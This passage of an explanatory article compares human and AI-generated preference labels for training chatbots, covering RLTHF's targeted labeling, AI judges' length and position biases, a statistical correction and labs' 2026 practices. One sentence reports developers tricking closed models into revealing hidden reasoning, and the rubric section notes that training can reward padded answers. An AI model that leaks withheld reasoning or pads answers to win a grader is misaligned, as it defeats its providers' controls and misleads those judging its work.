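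| Labels used in training | Conversations, GPT-4o labels | Summaries, GPT-4o labels | Summaries, GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| AI, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

On summaries, GPT-4o's labels were nearly as good as human ones. On conversations, they didn't improve the model, which scored 50%, no better than the starting point. This conflicts with the 2023 result, and the judge's prompt may be one reason. Xu and colleagues deliberately didn't fine-tune their prompt, because a company that trains models for customers may not be allowed to see all of those customers' data. Writing a good prompt for a judge takes some of the same skill as writing guidelines for people.

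An AI judge also scored the finished models, and it might favor the same kinds of answers as GPT-4o. But the models trained only on AI labels did worst, so this bias can't explain the ranking.

Ai2's evidence points the other way. Ai2 took the prompts from existing datasets, including NVIDIA's human-rated HelpSteer2, and generated new answers and GPT-4o labels for them. Models trained on the new versions did better than those trained on the originals. But Ai2 replaced the answers as well as the labels, and the newer models it used to write them probably gave better answers. The new version of UltraFeedback also produced better models, although the original labels already came from an AI judge.

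Skywork AI's experiments are less encouraging for teams that want to do without human labelers. Liu and colleagues' reward model gained only 0.1 points, which could be chance, when a group of language models filtered public comparisons, compared with 2.3 from human checking. Adding similar human-labeled examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by a further 0.9. Skywork then had models filter tens of millions of pairs with no more human labeling, and kept 26 million.

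The same paper compares reward models with chatbots that simply read two answers and pick one.

| Judge | Accuracy at predicting people's preferences | Average on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 70.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| NVIDIA's 2024 reward model, trained mainly on human labels | 64.2% | 71.6% |
| Skywork's best 8-billion-parameter model from the 26 million pairs | 77.3% | 85.8% |

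So by 2024, a newcomer could get about as good a judge by calling GPT-4o as by training one on NVIDIA's human data. AI judges have since improved on questions with right answers. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2% at its highest setting, compared with 80.0% for Skywork's model and 59.8% for GPT-4o. A newcomer using such a judge needs no labelers for code or mathematics, but the result is little evidence that it can judge tone.

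### Which comparisons should people judge?

Targeted human labels did best in all three columns of the *RLTHF* results. The researchers found the doubtful pairs as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from the labels.
2. The researchers sort the pairs by how far the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice above the other answer. If the gap is large, they trust the label.
3. If the reward model strongly favors the other answer, GPT-4o has probably made a mistake, so they swap the label without asking anyone.
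4. People judge some of the remaining pairs at the doubtful end of the list.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated several times, and the trusted AI labels. Then the process starts again.

In a five-round test, accuracy on the conversations rose from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without any human labels, it reached only 75.7%, so the reward model couldn't correct GPT-4o's mistakes by itself.

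These accuracy figures look too high for ordinary data. Anthropic's final reward model predicted at most 74% of its workers' choices. The test pairs in *RLTHF* were probably much cleaner, which would make the mistakes easier to find. Xu and colleagues suggest that their mixture beat the full set of human labels because it left out noisy ones. This is plausible because Anthropic's workers and researchers often disagreed.

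Lambert reports that *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025) similarly found that the best mixture sends hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. He also says that no study has worked out the right balance across all subjects.

Routing can also reduce spending on AI judges, which cost more to run than a reward model when a developer needs millions of scores during training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the judge only when the reward model is uncertain. They found that strong judges that reason through a problem performed better on unfamiliar inputs than reward models trained on human preferences.

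### Judges' biases

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels from a biased judge doesn't correct the bias, because the judge makes the same mistake every time. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three known biases: AI judges favor longer answers, answers from models like themselves, and whichever answer comes first. Skywork shuffled the order of the answers and combined votes from several models, which helps with the last two but doesn't remove a preference for length that all the models share. People often share that preference too.

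Xia and colleagues also warn that adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels doesn't generally correct the bias. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs, while people would pick it in 55%. Replacing 1,000 of the AI labels with human ones lowers the share only to 69.85%.

Their remedy is to use the human labels to measure the bias. On the 1,000 pairs that have both labels, the AI picks the longer answer 15 points too often. Subtracting 15 from the AI's 70% gives the right figure, 55%. The researchers apply the same idea to the training loss:

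corrected loss = loss on all AI labels − average of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label) on the pairs that have both.

They also reweight the pairs with human labels if their answers came from a different model than the rest.

On Anthropic's conversations, a small model tuned on a plain mixture of human and "AI" labels won 55.3% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers. The corrected method won 67.1%, close to the 68.0% from human labels alone. But the researchers had made the "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the human ones at random. Random flips add noise rather than a steady preference for long answers, so by Lambert's rule these labels are more like bad human data than AI data. In another test, a large model stood in for the human labelers and a small one for the AI judge. The results support the arithmetic, but they don't show how much real human labels would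 improve on a modern AI judge.

### Depending on a rival's model

A team that copies a rival's chatbot also needs the rival's permission. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Lambert says that closed services also stopped returning their models' full reasoning, so some developers tried to trick the models into outputting it and others turned to open models.

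Open models have made proprietary AI judges easier to replace. Ai2 had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, then tuned a model on each set of labels. The tuned model averaged 57.3 on Ai2's tests with GPT-4o's labels and 57.2 with labels from Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. Labels from the other three judges led to averages between 56.6 and 57.0, and differences this small could easily be chance. However, Meta had tuned the Llama judge on its own human comparisons, so a team that uses it still relies on a large company's labelers.

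### What mix do the labs use in 2026?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still don't disclose what share of their preference data comes from people. Lambert says that AI feedback is now the default but that the leading labs treat human preference data as a substantial competitive advantage. Anthropic still uses a constitution, though its methods have changed a great deal since 2022.

AI feedback has also moved beyond choosing between two answers. Lambert describes how developers now use rubrics to train models on tasks that have no single correct answer. In one published method, a model writes a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each prompt and gives each item a weight. Another model scores answers against the list. For the kettle question, the rubric might give 5 points for the amount of vinegar, 4 for rinsing the kettle, 3 for the soaking time and −1 for irrelevant material. The 150-word answer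 scores 12 and the padded one 11. Without the last item the two would tie and training would not discourage padding, so someone still has to notice the bad habit before a rubric can penalize it.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested a related method, training a model against written specifications for each prompt, and had both AI judges and people compare it with the original model. The majority of four AI judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. The human majority preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, the trained model won 83% of the time with AI judges and 85% with people, so the AI judges didn't favor it more than people did. But they often picked a winner where people saw no difference. The test was small and the people weren't experts.

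Labs still pay people where models are weak judges or where they want human taste, as with Mercor's specialists and OpenAI's Project Lily. Lambert says people also write prompts and work on tasks that are hard for the best models. He isn't sure the labs' advantage comes from paid comparisons, and suggests it could come more from users' requests and feedback.
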